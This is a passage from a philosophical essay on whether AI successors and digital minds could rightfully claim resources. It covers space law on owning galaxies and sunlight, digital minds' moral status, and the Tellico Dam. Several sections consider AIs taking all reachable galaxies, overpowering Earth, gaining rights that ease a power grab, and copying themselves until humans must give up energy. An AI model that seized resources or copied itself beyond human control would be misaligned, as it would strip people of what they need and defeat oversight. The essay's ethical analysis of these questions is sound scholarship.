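Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well. Some say pleasant experiences, and others say getting what one wants. A system could solve every open problem in mathematics and have neither. A third view counts knowledge and achievement as good in themselves. Even on this view, a brilliant machine would be well off only if it were someone who had the knowledge, since a library contains a great deal of knowledge and is not well off.

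Skill is a poor guide to happiness even among humans, whom we know to be conscious. A great mathematician can be less happy than a baby who cannot count. A skilled AI has a good life only if it feels something and what it feels is mostly good, and evidence of ability by itself supports neither claim.

Shiller's comparison of artificial minds to animals is a better argument than one from skill alone. He says that if a creature behaves like us because of similar mental processes, we should think its experiences are similar too. The comparison depends on the processes as well as the behaviour, and a language model learns from text by people who describe their joys and fears, so it could produce such descriptions whether or not it felt anything. Although Sutton is enthusiastic about succession, he told Patel that language models only mimic people and have no real goals. Patel disagreed and pointed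 to a model that had won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepted that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but thought this was very different from learning how the world works.

The anthropologist Terrence Deacon uses a similar idea when he calls AI a "deep fake of intelligence" in another episode of the successor podcast, Faggella's *Terrence Deacon*. The phrase suits feelings better than intelligence, because a correct proof is correct however the system found it, but a system might describe happiness convincingly without feeling any.

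Artificial creatures might still be able to have wonderful lives, and Shiller warns that a better understanding of the mind might one day remove the doubt. But his argument gives people no reason to act before then. On Bostrom's scale, waiting another thousand years for research would lose about a millionth of what the future could hold, whereas replacing humanity with machines that feel nothing could lose all of it.

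## Resources in space that nobody uses yet

Most of the resources that AI successors could use are very far from Earth. Carlsmith cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that about twenty billion galaxies are within reach, more than two for every person alive. The surplus form of the better-use argument looks stronger here than it did in America or Australia, because humans neither use nor need other galaxies and, as far as anyone knows, settling them would displace nobody.

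### Owning the ice and owning the crater

The main law is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Under Article I, every state may explore and use space freely and have access to all areas of celestial bodies, but under Article II, no nation may appropriate any part of space, even "by means of use or occupation".

Locke and Vattel both thought that people could acquire empty land by using it. Under Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, a state that farmed on the Moon for a century would own its greenhouses but not the ground beneath them. Although nobody owns space, it is therefore not *terra nullius*, which is unowned land that a state can acquire by occupying it.

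The Outer Space Treaty has no article on mining. In the *U.S. Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act* of 2015, Congress entitled American citizens to own and sell any water, minerals or other non-living "space resource" they obtain. It also declared that the United States was not claiming sovereignty over any celestial body or ownership of one. A company can therefore own ice it extracts from a crater without owning the crater. Locke made a similar distinction when he wrote that a fish belongs to whoever catches it, while the ocean remains common to mankind.

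Su (2022), in *Legal status of abiotic resources in outer space*, defends this distinction by arguing that the ban on appropriation is meant to prevent conflicts over rival territorial claims. But the European Society of International Law's *Space Mining in Practice* calls the legality of space mining "highly controversial among states and experts alike". *For All Mankind?* (2023) reports that Russia has objected to national laws that legalise the appropriation of extracted minerals.

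The distinction works well as long as miners take only a little. Suppose a crater holds 100 tonnes of ice and the first company to arrive removes 95. The crater is still open to everyone, but nobody else has much reason to go there, and the ice will not come back the way fish stocks can after fishing. A company could even grind up a small asteroid, own all the material and sell it, without ever having owned the asteroid.

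In NASA's *The Artemis Accords* (2020), the United States and seven other countries affirmed the American position that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". They also agreed to set up safety zones around their operations, and to notify one another and coordinate before working inside someone else's zone. The signatories promised to respect free access, and each zone is temporary, ending when the operation does. But a mine on the best ice could still keep rivals at a distance for decades.

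The Accords are a political commitment about the Moon, Mars, comets and asteroids, and do not change the treaty. Space Daily's *The treaty that governs the Moon was written in 1967* (2026) reported that the Accords had 70 signatories in August 2026 and that the treaty created no court or police force to enforce its ban on owning the Moon.

### Negotiations in 2025 and 2026

A United Nations working group has been drafting non-binding principles on space resources since 2025. *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (Freeland and Ahmed, 2025) repeats the ban on appropriation and proposes that states give "due regard" to the interests of countries that cannot yet mine in space but may wish to later.

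The members have found it harder to agree on whether miners own what they extract. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) shows that in October 2025 they still had no common understanding on a clause like the one in the Accords. *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (Ünüvar, 2026) describes a tidier draft that the group published in September 2026, which governments can still change. The group hopes to reach consensus by 2027, according to the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*.

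For now, governments have only the 1967 treaty, which they interpret differently. The space lawyer Michelle Hanlon argued in October 2026 that the treaty is too vague to settle disputes over lunar territory, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Space Law Expert Calls 1967 Treaty Too Vague for Modern Moon Race* (2026).

### An AI with no state behind it

The Outer Space Treaty covers states, international organisations and "non-governmental entities" such as companies. If a company sent an AI to mine an asteroid today, the law would treat the AI as equipment. The state that registered the spacecraft would keep jurisdiction over it, and the company's government would have to authorise and supervise the mission. Under American law, an American company would own whatever the AI mined.

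An AI that answered to no government could take a galaxy without breaking the law, but it would not gain legal title to it. Article II would not bind the AI, because it would not be a party to the treaty and no state would be responsible for what it did. The AI also could not rely on the freedom to use space, which Article I grants to states.

The Outer Space Treaty doesn't give humanity as a whole ownership of the stars either. Article I calls the exploration and use of space "the province of all mankind", but doesn't apply that phrase to the stars themselves. The Moon Agreement of 1979 goes further and declares the Moon's resources "the common heritage of mankind", but it covers only the solar system, and only 18 countries had ratified it by 2020. President Trump rejected the agreement that year in an executive order, which also states that the United States does not view space as a global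 commons. The order is printed in the United States Code's *Space Resource Commercial Exploration and Utilization* (2023).

### Why neither humans nor AIs may take everything

Suppose the world's governments declared that every reachable galaxy was reserved for human beings. The declaration would give no more title than the popes' division of the world between Castile and Portugal under Vattel's rule that a claim without occupation gives none. Locke's rule against spoilage also counts against it. Stars burn their fuel whether or not anyone uses the energy, so reserving a galaxy for later use resembles fencing off fruit and letting it rot. Bostrom tried to measure this loss in *Astronomical Waste*.

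The same rules limit an AI that reaches these resources first. Sending a small probe to each galaxy would not count as occupying it, just as a navigator did not occupy a coast by leaving a monument on the beach. Vattel also tied expansion to need, so an AI civilisation that could live well on one galaxy would have no claim to a second.

But an AI might build around every star it reached and keep copying itself until it needed them all. Neither Vattel's rule nor the spoilage rule would forbid this, since the AI would have occupied the galaxies, worked them and come to depend on them. Locke's proviso would forbid it, because an AI that takes all twenty billion galaxies leaves nothing for others, however well it uses them. The proviso would still let the AI take one galaxy, just as it lets a man drink from a river, because practically everything is left for others.

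The proviso also applies to humans. If they arrived first and took everything, they would wrong any AIs whose interests count morally. Under the surplus form of the argument, then, neither humanity nor any AI has the right to shut the other out of the galaxies. To justify shutting humanity out, a supporter of AI successors would have to add that the most efficient user may take the whole surplus, and neither Locke nor Vattel thought so.

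It is harder to decide what counts as "enough, and as good" for those who come later. If an AI left humanity 1 percent of the reachable galaxies, humanity would have 200 million, far more than people could use for a very long time. But because the universe is expanding, some galaxies that a traveller could reach by leaving today will be out of reach for someone who leaves much later. A share of only the most distant galaxies could be worthless by the time humans were ready to go, so a fair share for the slower party would have to include galaxies close enough for it to reach. Freeland and Ahmed's "due regard" for countries that cannot yet mine rests on a similar idea.

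### A race to settle empty land

Carlsmith thinks distant galaxies are not "ours" in any meaningful sense, even though some futurists call them "our cosmic endowment". He returns to his law-abiding paperclip-makers and supposes they are cleverer and better organised than everyone else. They come to own most of what there is through honest trade, and most of the future's resources go into paperclips, while everyone else keeps a secure and very large backyard.

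He compares this contest to two countries racing to settle uninhabited territory, and contrasts it with a country defending itself against an invader. Both sides may try to win the race, but losing it does not justify the violence that an invasion would. He still thinks the result matters enormously. He points out that whole lines of humans and animals have died out for lack of land, and that most wars are fought over it.

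These views are compatible. A doctor may want an empty lot to become a clinic and bid as much as she can for it, but a casino that outbids her has not robbed her. People can likewise hope that the galaxies will hold joy rather than paperclips, and work towards that, without claiming to own them.

The comparison is less comforting if the winner cannot be trusted. Carlsmith stipulates that the paperclip-makers will go on respecting everyone's backyards. In a real race nobody could be sure of that, and a civilisation with billions of galaxies could overpower Earth. Humans would then have a reason to stop it from taking some of those resources, even if they had no use for them themselves. This self-defence argument supports a balance of power. It would not entitle humans to everything, because AIs could have the same fear of humans.

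### Whether the galaxies are empty

Carlsmith stresses that his comparison depends on the word "uninhabited", and he admits that the parallel with colonialism is close. Joseph Banks had seen only the coast of Australia when he guessed that the interior was empty. Astronomers have found no sign of life beyond Earth, but they could easily miss forests or villages in another galaxy.

Distance makes it harder to tell whether a galaxy's resources are unused. Light from a galaxy a billion light years away shows it as it was a billion years ago, and a ship would need more than another billion years to get there, so settlers would be relying on evidence at least two billion years old when they arrived. Two billion years ago, the only life on Earth was microscopic. Settlers would have to look again on arrival and be prepared to leave if they found the place inhabited, and it would be safer to agree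 to this before they set out.

American law covers part of this problem. Because Congress defined space resources as non-living, a company gets no rights over organisms it finds. But the definition includes water, so the company might own the ice the organisms live in.

If a galaxy is empty, nobody's survival depends on it now. Unlike the hunters in Locke's America, a human who never hears of the galaxy loses nothing when an AI settles there. Future people might need distant resources, but they could make the same claim about almost anything. The proviso already protects them to some extent by requiring the first settlers to leave a share.

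### The Sun's output

The Sun is different because everyone on Earth depends on it. Earth intercepts less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light, and people use almost none of the rest. An AI could surround the Sun with solar collectors, leave a gap for the light that reaches Earth, and argue that it had taken only the surplus.

People's claim to the sunlight that reaches Earth is as strong as any claim in this history. Farmers grow crops with it, which meets Locke's test of labour, and nobody could survive without it, which meets Vattel's test of need. No payment could make up for losing it.

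However, leaving a gap would not be enough to protect people. Whatever an AI did with the captured energy, nearly all of it would eventually turn into heat. If the collectors orbited closer to the Sun than Earth does and radiated that heat evenly in all directions, Earth would receive its usual sunlight plus almost as much energy again in infrared, which would be lethal. The AI would have to direct the heat away from Earth or capture much less of the light. People therefore have a claim to limit what others do with the rest of the Sun's output, even though they do not use it, much as a village can object to a dam upstream that would flood its fields.

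Existing law gives this claim little support. Article IX of the treaty covers harm to Earth's environment only when the harm comes from bringing in extraterrestrial matter, and neither shade nor heat is matter. Freeland and Ahmed add the words "or otherwise", which would cover both. But their draft also contains a bracketed phrase, still under negotiation, that excludes solar energy from the definition of space resources. If that phrase stays, the draft might apply to a mine that supplied metal for the collectors but not to the collectors themselves. People would then have to rely on the treaty's general duty to show due regard for other states' interests, which an AI with no state behind it would not owe.

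## If digital minds come to need what humans hold

People's strongest claim to the sunlight that reaches Earth is that they would die without it. A digital mind that ran on solar power could make the same claim. If it had moral status, so that its interests counted for its own sake, it might ask humans for resources because it needed those resources to survive or would get more good out of them than humans do.

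Only the appeal to greater benefit is a better-use argument. Waldron's supersession argument supports only the appeal to need, because the strangers in his waterhole stories have a claim to the water only if they cannot survive without it.

Nobody knows whether any current AI system has moral status. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman (2026), says that AIs do not feel or suffer and are "internally hollow". He quotes Anthropic, which makes Claude, as "not sure whether Claude is a moral patient". *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) calls the question of whether models have welfare interests "uncertain and contested". *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) combined 13 views of consciousness and found that the evidence weighs against 2024 language models being conscious,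 but not decisively. This finding is weaker than Suleyman's flat denial, though it concerns models that are now two years old.

### Nozick's utility monster

Robert Nozick invented the utility monster in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism. Utilitarians usually have a good reason to share resources, because a tenth loaf of bread does a person much less good than the first. But the monster's enjoyment never declines, however many loaves it eats. If it always gains more from a loaf than a hungry person would, a utilitarian has to give it every loaf, and even let it eat people if it gains more than they lose.

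The philosopher Derek Parfit found it hard to imagine a life millions of times more worth living than the best human life, but he pointed out that one population can easily be millions of times larger than another. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could surpass humans in both quality of life and number, and they describe nine ways in which such minds might gain more welfare from the same resources.

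Three of these ways concern copying, upkeep and speed. Anyone with the hardware could copy a digital mind in moments. Each copy would need few resources, since it would need no house or medicine. If the energy that supports one human for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 times as many months of life. And because computer hardware is much faster than neurons, a digital mind might live through thousands of years of experience in one calendar year.

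Designers of digital minds could also leave out the boredom that makes human pleasures fade, and they might make the pleasures stronger. Shulman and Bostrom note that an animal can lose all its future offspring by standing in a fire for a few moments, but it cannot gain nearly as much from any single meal. Evolution may therefore have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures, and designers would not have to copy that imbalance.

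The remaining ways depend on what makes a life go well. If a good life means getting what one wants, designers could create minds with very strong desires, or with desires that are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish for at least fourteen stars to exist. If knowledge, friendship and achievement are good in themselves, a digital mind could have more of each than a human. Size may matter too, because it would be a coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient at producing welfare. Vast numbers of tiny minds, or a few enormous ones, might be more efficient.

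Some of these advantages give a mind no claim to anyone's land. A mind that wants only for fourteen stars to exist already has what it wants and would not benefit from more resources. Strong desires raise a different problem, which Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge. A mind's choices show which of its own desires are stronger, but not that it wants something a thousand times more than you do.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that Shulman and Bostrom do not distinguish one mind that outweighs a human from many minds that do so collectively. Nozick's example is repellent partly because a single creature takes everything, whereas ten thousand ordinary minds that each need a little are more like a crowd of refugees.

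The crowd also seems more likely, at least in the near term. *Futures with Digital Minds* surveyed 67 experts in early 2025. Their median forecast was that within five years of the first digital mind, digital minds would together match the welfare capacity of a billion humans. But they expected minds with more than a thousand times a human's capacity to account for only 7.5 percent of digital welfare after ten years. The survey probably included too many people who take digital minds seriously, so their doubts about monsters are stronger evidence than their forecast of rapid growth.

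### Which moral theories favour digital minds

A utilitarian who cares only about total welfare would give everything to the digital minds that produce welfare most efficiently and let humanity die out, unless humans were still useful to those minds. Many other moral theories would give digital minds less, but few would give them nothing.

Some philosophers think we have a duty to make existing people happy but no duty to create new happy people. On this view, nobody has to create digital minds, and creating them would be wrong if it harmed people who already exist. The philosopher Nicholas Agar makes a similar argument against creating posthumans with a greater capacity for well-being. But this reasoning protects humans only until digital minds exist, because from then on their welfare counts like anyone else's.

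A theory that gives priority to the worst off would protect hungry humans from a blissful utility monster, but it would protect them much less from digital minds that are about to be deleted. Shulman and Bostrom expect that companies might routinely erase older minds to make room for newer ones, so many digital minds could have short lives and a strong claim to resources that would extend them.

Theories of rights are better for humans because they generally treat giving away one's own property as admirable but optional, and taking other people's as wrong. Theories that base justice on a bargain would also protect humans, but only while humans had something to bargain with. Shulman and Bostrom warn that this approach comes close to "might makes right".

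"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" proposes a compromise in which digital minds receive 99.99 percent of all resources and humans 0.01 percent. A utilitarian would lose only one part in ten thousand compared with giving digital minds everything. Humans might find the result at least 90 percent as good as having everything themselves, because digital minds would make the world so much richer. This works if there is an enormous amount to divide. If twenty billion galaxies are reachable, 0.01 percent is two million galaxies, but in a world with only 1,000 units of energy, humans would get a tenth of a unit.

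### Fourteen months of copying

Suppose 100 humans hold 1,000 units of energy a month and each needs 1 to survive, which leaves 900 to spare. Someone creates a digital mind that needs 0.1 units a month, and the digital population then doubles every month.

| Doublings | Digital minds | Units they need | Units to spare after all needs | Equal share per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 899.9 | 9.9 |
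| 10 | 1,024 | 102.4 | 797.6 | 0.89 |
| 13 | 8,192 | 819.2 | 80.8 | 0.12 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 1,638.4 | None (738.4 short) | 0.06 |

If the waterhole reasoning applies, the humans must not let digital minds die while holding energy that they themselves do not need. By the thirteenth doubling, the humans would have to give up 819.2 units, leaving each of them with about 1.8 units instead of 10. Everyone would still be alive, but the humans would have lost most of their energy without doing anything wrong.

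At the fourteenth doubling, the digital minds need more than all 1,000 units, so the humans could not save them all even by starving. The humans' last 100 units would support another 1,000 digital minds, which is less than five days' growth at this rate.

Waldron's stories do not cover this case, because his waterhole can supply everyone who depends on it. Waldron shows that owners must share when sharing can save everyone, but not who should go without when there isn't enough. Grotius's rule about necessity settles this by protecting an owner in equal need, so the humans could keep their last 100 units.

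Digital minds might also be able to reduce their energy needs by running more slowly. Shulman and Bostrom think the cost of running a mind would rise roughly in line with its speed, at least up to high speeds. If so, all 16,384 minds could live on 900 units by running at 55 percent of their normal speed, whereas humans cannot halve their need for food by living more slowly. But this would help only for a while, because after twenty doublings the minds would have to run at less than 1 percent of normal speed.

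No population can double every month for long, and the main limit may be demand. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) projects hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and perhaps billions by 2050, counting systems with traits such as stable goals and a personality, whether or not they are conscious. Shiller thinks the number will depend more on how many such systems people want than on how much computing power is available. That is reassuring as long as people decide how many minds to make. But some experts in the 2025 survey thought that copying, including by the minds themselves, could become the main source of new minds unless regulation restricted it.

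### Need that somebody chose to create

Unlike the drought in Waldron's stories, which nobody causes, each new digital mind exists because somebody decided to make it. The humans might reasonably tell that person to look after the mind.

But the owners of Waldron's waterhole have to share even with the invaders' small children, who did nothing wrong. A new digital mind did not ask to exist either. Its maker may have acted badly, but its need is just as great, and the mind is not responsible for having that need.

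The comparison is less convincing when a mind copies itself. Unlike an infant, the copy remembers deciding to make a copy. Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice. If the copy is a new person, it made no decisions before it existed, so its memory of choosing is misleading. If it is the same person, it did choose, and that person might survive as long as one copy keeps running, which would require 0.1 units rather than the 1,638.4 needed to run all 16,384 copies.

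Even counting digital minds is difficult. As Shiller points out, one model on one group of chips might produce the conversation of a hundred virtual friends. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) cites the philosopher David Chalmers for the concern that a single widely used model may be many moral patients. So humans could agree to meet every digital mind's needs without knowing how much they had promised.

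If humans must meet digital minds' needs no matter who created the minds, people could obtain resources by creating minds that need them. Critics of supersession raised the same worry about stolen land, and Waldron replied that governments should stop an unjust settlement early.

Waldron's reply works because the settlement is unjust from the start, but making a digital mind isn't necessarily unjust. After ten doublings the minds use only about 11 percent of the spare energy, so a mind that copies itself then deprives nobody of anything they need. To apply Waldron's reply, the humans would have to argue that it is wrong to create beings you cannot support and leave others to keep them alive. That seems right, and most people would apply the same rule to a man who could father a thousand children a month.

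Stopping the copying early is also easier to justify than removing settlers, because a mind that hasn't been made yet has no home to lose. But the humans would have to act while there still seemed to be plenty to spare. Once the extra minds exist, letting them die to discourage other makers would punish the minds for their makers' choices.

### Four responses and what they cost

The humans could share everything. If they divided the energy equally, each human and digital mind would get less than 1 unit by the tenth doubling, and the humans would begin to starve even though the supply exceeded everyone's combined needs by nearly 800 units. Shulman and Bostrom describe the same problem for a basic income that a government pays equally to humans and digital minds. Dividing the energy in proportion to need would prevent shortages until the fourteenth doubling, when everyone would get about 58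 percent of what they needed. The humans could then save the most lives by giving up all their energy, since 1,000 units can support either 10,000 digital minds or 9,000 digital minds and 100 humans. Full sharing could therefore leave every human dead and more than 6,000 digital minds still without energy.

A protected minimum would let humans keep 100 units of energy however many digital minds there were, though 1,000 digital minds could have lived on that energy instead. Shulman and Bostrom compare such a privilege to the support that societies give to elderly and disabled people, whose needs can be expensive. But they also ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would be like a doctrine of racial supremacy. Humans could answer this better by relying on Grotius's rule about equal need, which would also protect a digital mind's last tenth of a unit.

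This minimum might be hard to maintain if digital minds could vote and outnumbered humans by more than 160 to 1. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating digital minds so that a large majority want to uphold it. The minds' consent would then be worth less, because the people who benefited from it would have designed it. Shulman and Bostrom reply that programmers have to give a mind some preferences, and that nature supplies no default. That is fair, but it does not explain why the programmers should choose preferences that favour themselves.

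A third approach is to make whoever creates a mind pay for its upkeep. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that creators could post a bond in advance. This would protect humans who never made a digital mind. The burden would fall mainly on companies, which the experts surveyed in 2025 expected to produce most digital minds. But only the rich could then afford to create minds. Liability also fails when the creator runs out of money. A company whose minds had doubled fourteen times would owe more energy than exists, and its innocent minds would again need help from everyone else.

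Digital minds might be able to support themselves if they could own property and make contracts, rights that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) discusses giving them. The same paper warns that some rights could make it easier for AIs to take power. Shulman and Bostrom add that competition among copies could push wages down to the cost of running a machine, which may be too little for a human to live on. If so, digital minds would support themselves, but humans without property would need help.

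The humans could instead limit copying to keep the number of digital minds at or below 9,000, and everyone could live. Most people would resent such a limit on reproduction if a government imposed it on them. But Shulman and Bostrom argue that humans would accept limits too if they could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste. They also suggest that someone who makes copies might have to share one vote with the copies, so that nobody could win an election by copying.

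Even a utilitarian should find the loss from this limit small. The energy could never support more than 10,000 digital minds, so the limit prevents at most 1,000 lives that could have continued. A protected minimum would lose the same number of lives, but those minds would already exist and would have to die. Limiting copies early is therefore the best of the four responses, provided someone can enforce it everywhere. A complete ban is harder to justify. The experts in the 2025 survey leaned only slightly towards a moratorium on digital minds until 2040, and some feared that it would delay their creation until more was at stake.

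A fair limit would also have to apply to humans. In this example, 900 more humans would use up all the spare energy, just as 9,000 digital minds would.

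## The Tellico Dam and the taking of land from wild animals

People arguing about who would make the best use of land rarely consider the wild animals that live on it. In the 1970s, a dispute over the Tellico Dam in eastern Tennessee forced American judges and officials to take a three-inch fish into account. The dam project also took farms from local families and flooded the sites of Cherokee towns.

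### Farms, towns and a fish

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned corporation, began building the Tellico Dam on the Little Tennessee River in 1967. The dam would help generate enough electricity to heat about 20,000 homes, but its main purpose was to attract development to the shore of a new lake. TVA planned a town there for 42,000 people.

TVA acquired about 38,000 acres and planned to flood about 16,500 of them. Some 350 families had to move, and federal marshals evicted the last three owners who refused. The water would also cover Chota, once the Cherokee capital, and Tanasi, the town that gave Tennessee its name.

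Farmers, Cherokees and conservationists opposed the dam for years with little success, since eminent domain let TVA take the farms as long as it paid for them. In August 1973, David Etnier, a zoologist at the University of Tennessee, found an unfamiliar small perch in the river. He named it the snail darter because it eats snails. Smithsonian magazine's *A Tiny, ‘Endangered’ Fish Delayed a Dam’s Construction in the 1970s* reports that he told a local man, "Here's a little fish that might save your farm".

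Four months later Congress passed the Endangered Species Act, which forbids federal agencies to jeopardise a listed species or destroy its critical habitat. The government listed the snail darter in 1975. Its only known population, an estimated 10,000 to 15,000 fish, lived on clean gravel in fast, shallow water, and the lake would have destroyed that habitat.

A trial judge refused to stop the dam because it was about 80 percent complete and abandoning it would waste some $53 million. In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices disagreed. Chief Justice Warren Burger admitted that it might seem curious to halt a nearly finished dam, on which Congress had spent more than $100 million, for the sake of a small fish. But he found that Congress had meant to stop extinctions "whatever the cost" and made no exception for projects already under way, so he did not have to decide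 whether the river was worth more to the fish or to TVA.

The ruling did not give the snail darter a right to the river. Burger quoted a House committee report that called species "potential resources" that might contain cures for cancer. The report also said, "Sheer self-interest impels us to be cautious." The committee was mostly concerned with what people might lose. The Act also protects species rather than individual animals. TVA was moving some darters to the nearby Hiwassee River. If they had multiplied enough there for the government to take the species off its list, the Act would no longer have protected the fish left behind.

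The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians and a local landowners' association both filed briefs supporting the snail darter's defenders. Under the law, they had a better chance of saving the valley by protecting the fish's habitat than by defending their own ties to the land.

### A dam that did not pay

After the ruling, Congress created a committee of senior officials who could exempt a project from the Act only if they found that it had no reasonable alternative and that its benefits clearly outweighed those of any alternative that would conserve the species. In January 1979 they exempted a dam in Wyoming on condition that its builders limited their use of water and paid $7.5 million into a fund for whooping crane habitat, according to the Department of the Interior's *Endangered Species Committee Completes Report on Grayrocks and Tellico* (1979).

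The committee considered Tellico the same morning. Its staff compared two options, filling the lake or removing the earthen part of the dam and developing the valley for farming and recreation. The Department of the Interior (1979) published the staff's annual estimates for both with the transcript of the meeting.

| Millions of dollars a year | Fill the lake | Keep the river |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 6.5 | 5.1 |
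| Remaining costs, including land | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| Net result | −0.7 | −1.1 |

Both plans lost money. The lake would lose $0.4 million a year less than the river, which was hardly enough to show that its benefits clearly outweighed the river's. The costs also excluded everything TVA had already spent. Charles Schultze, the president's chief economic adviser, said that although the dam was 95 percent complete, finishing it still "doesn't pay, which says something about the original design". He pointed out that TVA could instead sell the land, which was worth about $40 million.

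The committee unanimously refused the exemption. Its staff had put no price on the fish or on the more than 200 archaeological sites in the valley, so the dam failed the economic assessment even without counting their loss. Someone who believed that a better use always justifies taking land should have opposed this dam.

Congress nevertheless required TVA to finish the dam, through a clause that supporters added to a spending bill. The clause applied notwithstanding the Endangered Species Act "or any other law", and President Jimmy Carter signed the bill in September 1979. TVA began filling the lake that November. The planned town had already failed because Boeing, its main private backer, had withdrawn in 1975. TVA later sold land on the shore to developers, who built retirement communities and golf resorts. Many of the families who had lost the land could not qualify to bid for it.

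### *Sequoyah v. TVA*

In October 1979, about seven weeks before the lake began to fill, three Cherokees and two Cherokee organisations sued to stop the flooding of the valley, arguing that it would violate their First Amendment right to freedom of religion. Ammoneta Sequoyah, a medicine man descended from the inventor of the Cherokee script, said he gathered medicine in the valley several times a year. He said a person's knowledge goes into the ground when the body is buried, and he believed he would lose his own knowledge of medicine if water covered the graves.

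The trial judge ruled against the Cherokee plaintiffs because the government owned the land. On appeal, in *Sequoyah v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (1980), the Sixth Circuit thought ownership should not decide the case, because the United States had expelled the Cherokee from the region. But it required the plaintiffs to show that the valley was central to their religion, and held by two votes to one that they had not. The majority thought the written statements showed "personal preference" and concern for history and culture, which the First Amendment does not protect.

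This distinction is hard to apply to a religion in which the dead keep their knowledge in the ground, because damaging the people's history also damages the religion. The majority noted that few Cherokees had visited the valley for religious purposes in the past century, but other people had owned the land throughout that time. In dissent, Judge Merritt accepted the centrality test but would have let the Cherokees present more evidence, since no court had clearly stated the test when they sued.

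The judges never weighed the lake's benefits against the loss of the sites, because they did not find that flooding the valley burdened the Cherokees' religion. If they had, the government would have needed a compelling reason for the flooding, and a lake that cost more than it returned would have been a weak reason.

### Whether the snail darter is a species

Conservationists moved snail darters to other rivers, where they multiplied, and biologists found more populations elsewhere. The government took the fish off the endangered species list in 2022. In January 2025 Ava Ghezelayagh, Thomas Near and colleagues published a study of its genes and anatomy in which they concluded that it was never a separate species. They classify it as an eastern population of the stargazing darter, which biologists described in 1886.

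Opponents of the Endangered Species Act quickly took up the finding. MTPR, a public radio station in Montana, quotes Senator Tom Cotton as saying that a zoologist "basically made up this species" to stop the dam. The study does not support that accusation, because it relies on genetic methods that nobody was using on these fish in 1973. Zygmunt Plater, the lawyer who argued the fish's case in the Supreme Court, rejects the new classification and calls the researchers "lumpers", a term for biologists who tend to merge species.

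Even if the study is right, the dam might have been illegal, because the Act can also protect a subspecies or a distinct population. The study did not examine whether the snail darter was either of these. Legal Planet's *What is a species* (2025) argues that the case would have come out the same way if the fish was one of them. The fish in the Little Tennessee lost just as much however the law classifies them.

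### How much land people have taken

The Tellico dispute was unusual because a law made the government consider the animals. People clear most habitat without considering the animals that live there. Our World in Data estimates that farming occupies about 45 percent of the world's habitable land, which excludes ice, desert and other barren ground. About four-fifths of that farmland is used for grazing or for growing livestock feed.

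In *The Global Biomass of Wild Mammals*, Lior Greenspoon and colleagues (2023) estimated that wild land mammals together weigh about 20 million tonnes. Humans weigh about 390 million tonnes and livestock about 630 million, more than thirty times as much as wild land mammals. Whales and other wild marine mammals add another 40 million tonnes.

*The Global Biomass of Mammals Since 1850* (2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as humans and domesticated mammals combined. The wild total has since fallen by more than half, while humans and domesticated mammals have grown to about 1,100 million tonnes. Much of the fall was in the oceans, where whalers killed whales without taking any land. On land, much of the loss came earlier. Yinon Bar-On and colleagues (2018) estimated that the mass of wild land mammals is about a seventh of what it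 was before the great extinctions of large animals that began tens of thousands of years ago. Human hunters probably played a large part in those extinctions.

Weight is a crude measure of what animals have lost, since one elephant weighs as much as a few hundred thousand mice. But these figures show that people have taken habitat on a far larger scale than any colonial government took land.

### The consistency test

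Most people think that humans may clear a forest for farmland even though the animals in it will die. If asked why, many would say that humans matter more than deer or fish. The consistency test asks whether they would accept the same reasoning from beings who claimed to matter more than humans:

1. Humans take habitat from wild animals because they value their own use of it more.
2. This is permissible because humans' mental capacities are far above those of the animals.
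3. If a gap that large makes it permissible to take land, it does so for whoever has the greater capacities.
4. There could be beings as far above humans as humans are above wild animals.
5. Those beings could permissibly take land from humans because they valued their own use of it more.

The successor Faggella imagines, "above man as man is above rodents", would be such a being. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one of the earlier steps.

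A farmer might reject the second step and say that people clear land because they need food. This is a better justification, but it covers only some of the land people have taken. Joseph Poore and Thomas Nemecek estimated in 2018 that the world could feed itself on about a quarter of its present farmland if everyone stopped eating animal products. Grotius's rule about necessity also makes an exception for an owner in equal need, and an animal that loses its habitat often dies. We can prefer the farmer even then only if we think his life matters more than the animal's, which brings back the second step.

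### A line at personhood

Many philosophers would reject the third step. They hold that persons, meaning self-aware beings who can reason about what to do, have a protection that other animals lack. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick discussed a view he called "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". On this view, we may harm an animal if the total benefit is great enough, but we may not sacrifice one person for the benefit of others.

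This would protect humans, as persons, from a superior being, no matter how much more the being would gain from their land. It would also limit what humans do to animals. A utilitarian has to count the animals' losses and show that the gain is larger. The Tellico Dam's supporters could not show a larger gain even without counting the animals' losses.

But Nozick saw that the rule against sacrificing a person for others might protect people only from other people. Humans could then be in a middle position, in which they may not sacrifice one another but a higher being may sacrifice them. He did not think that a moral line between people and animals settled whether there might be another above people.

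In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), Allen Buchanan gives a reason to think there is no further line above personhood. He treats personhood as a threshold. Those who can respond to reasons and hold one another accountable have the full status of persons, and having more of these abilities does not raise that status. For example, a brilliant lawyer may understand a promise much better than her client, but she has no greater right to have promises to her kept. A mouse falls below the threshold and cannot take part in promising at all.

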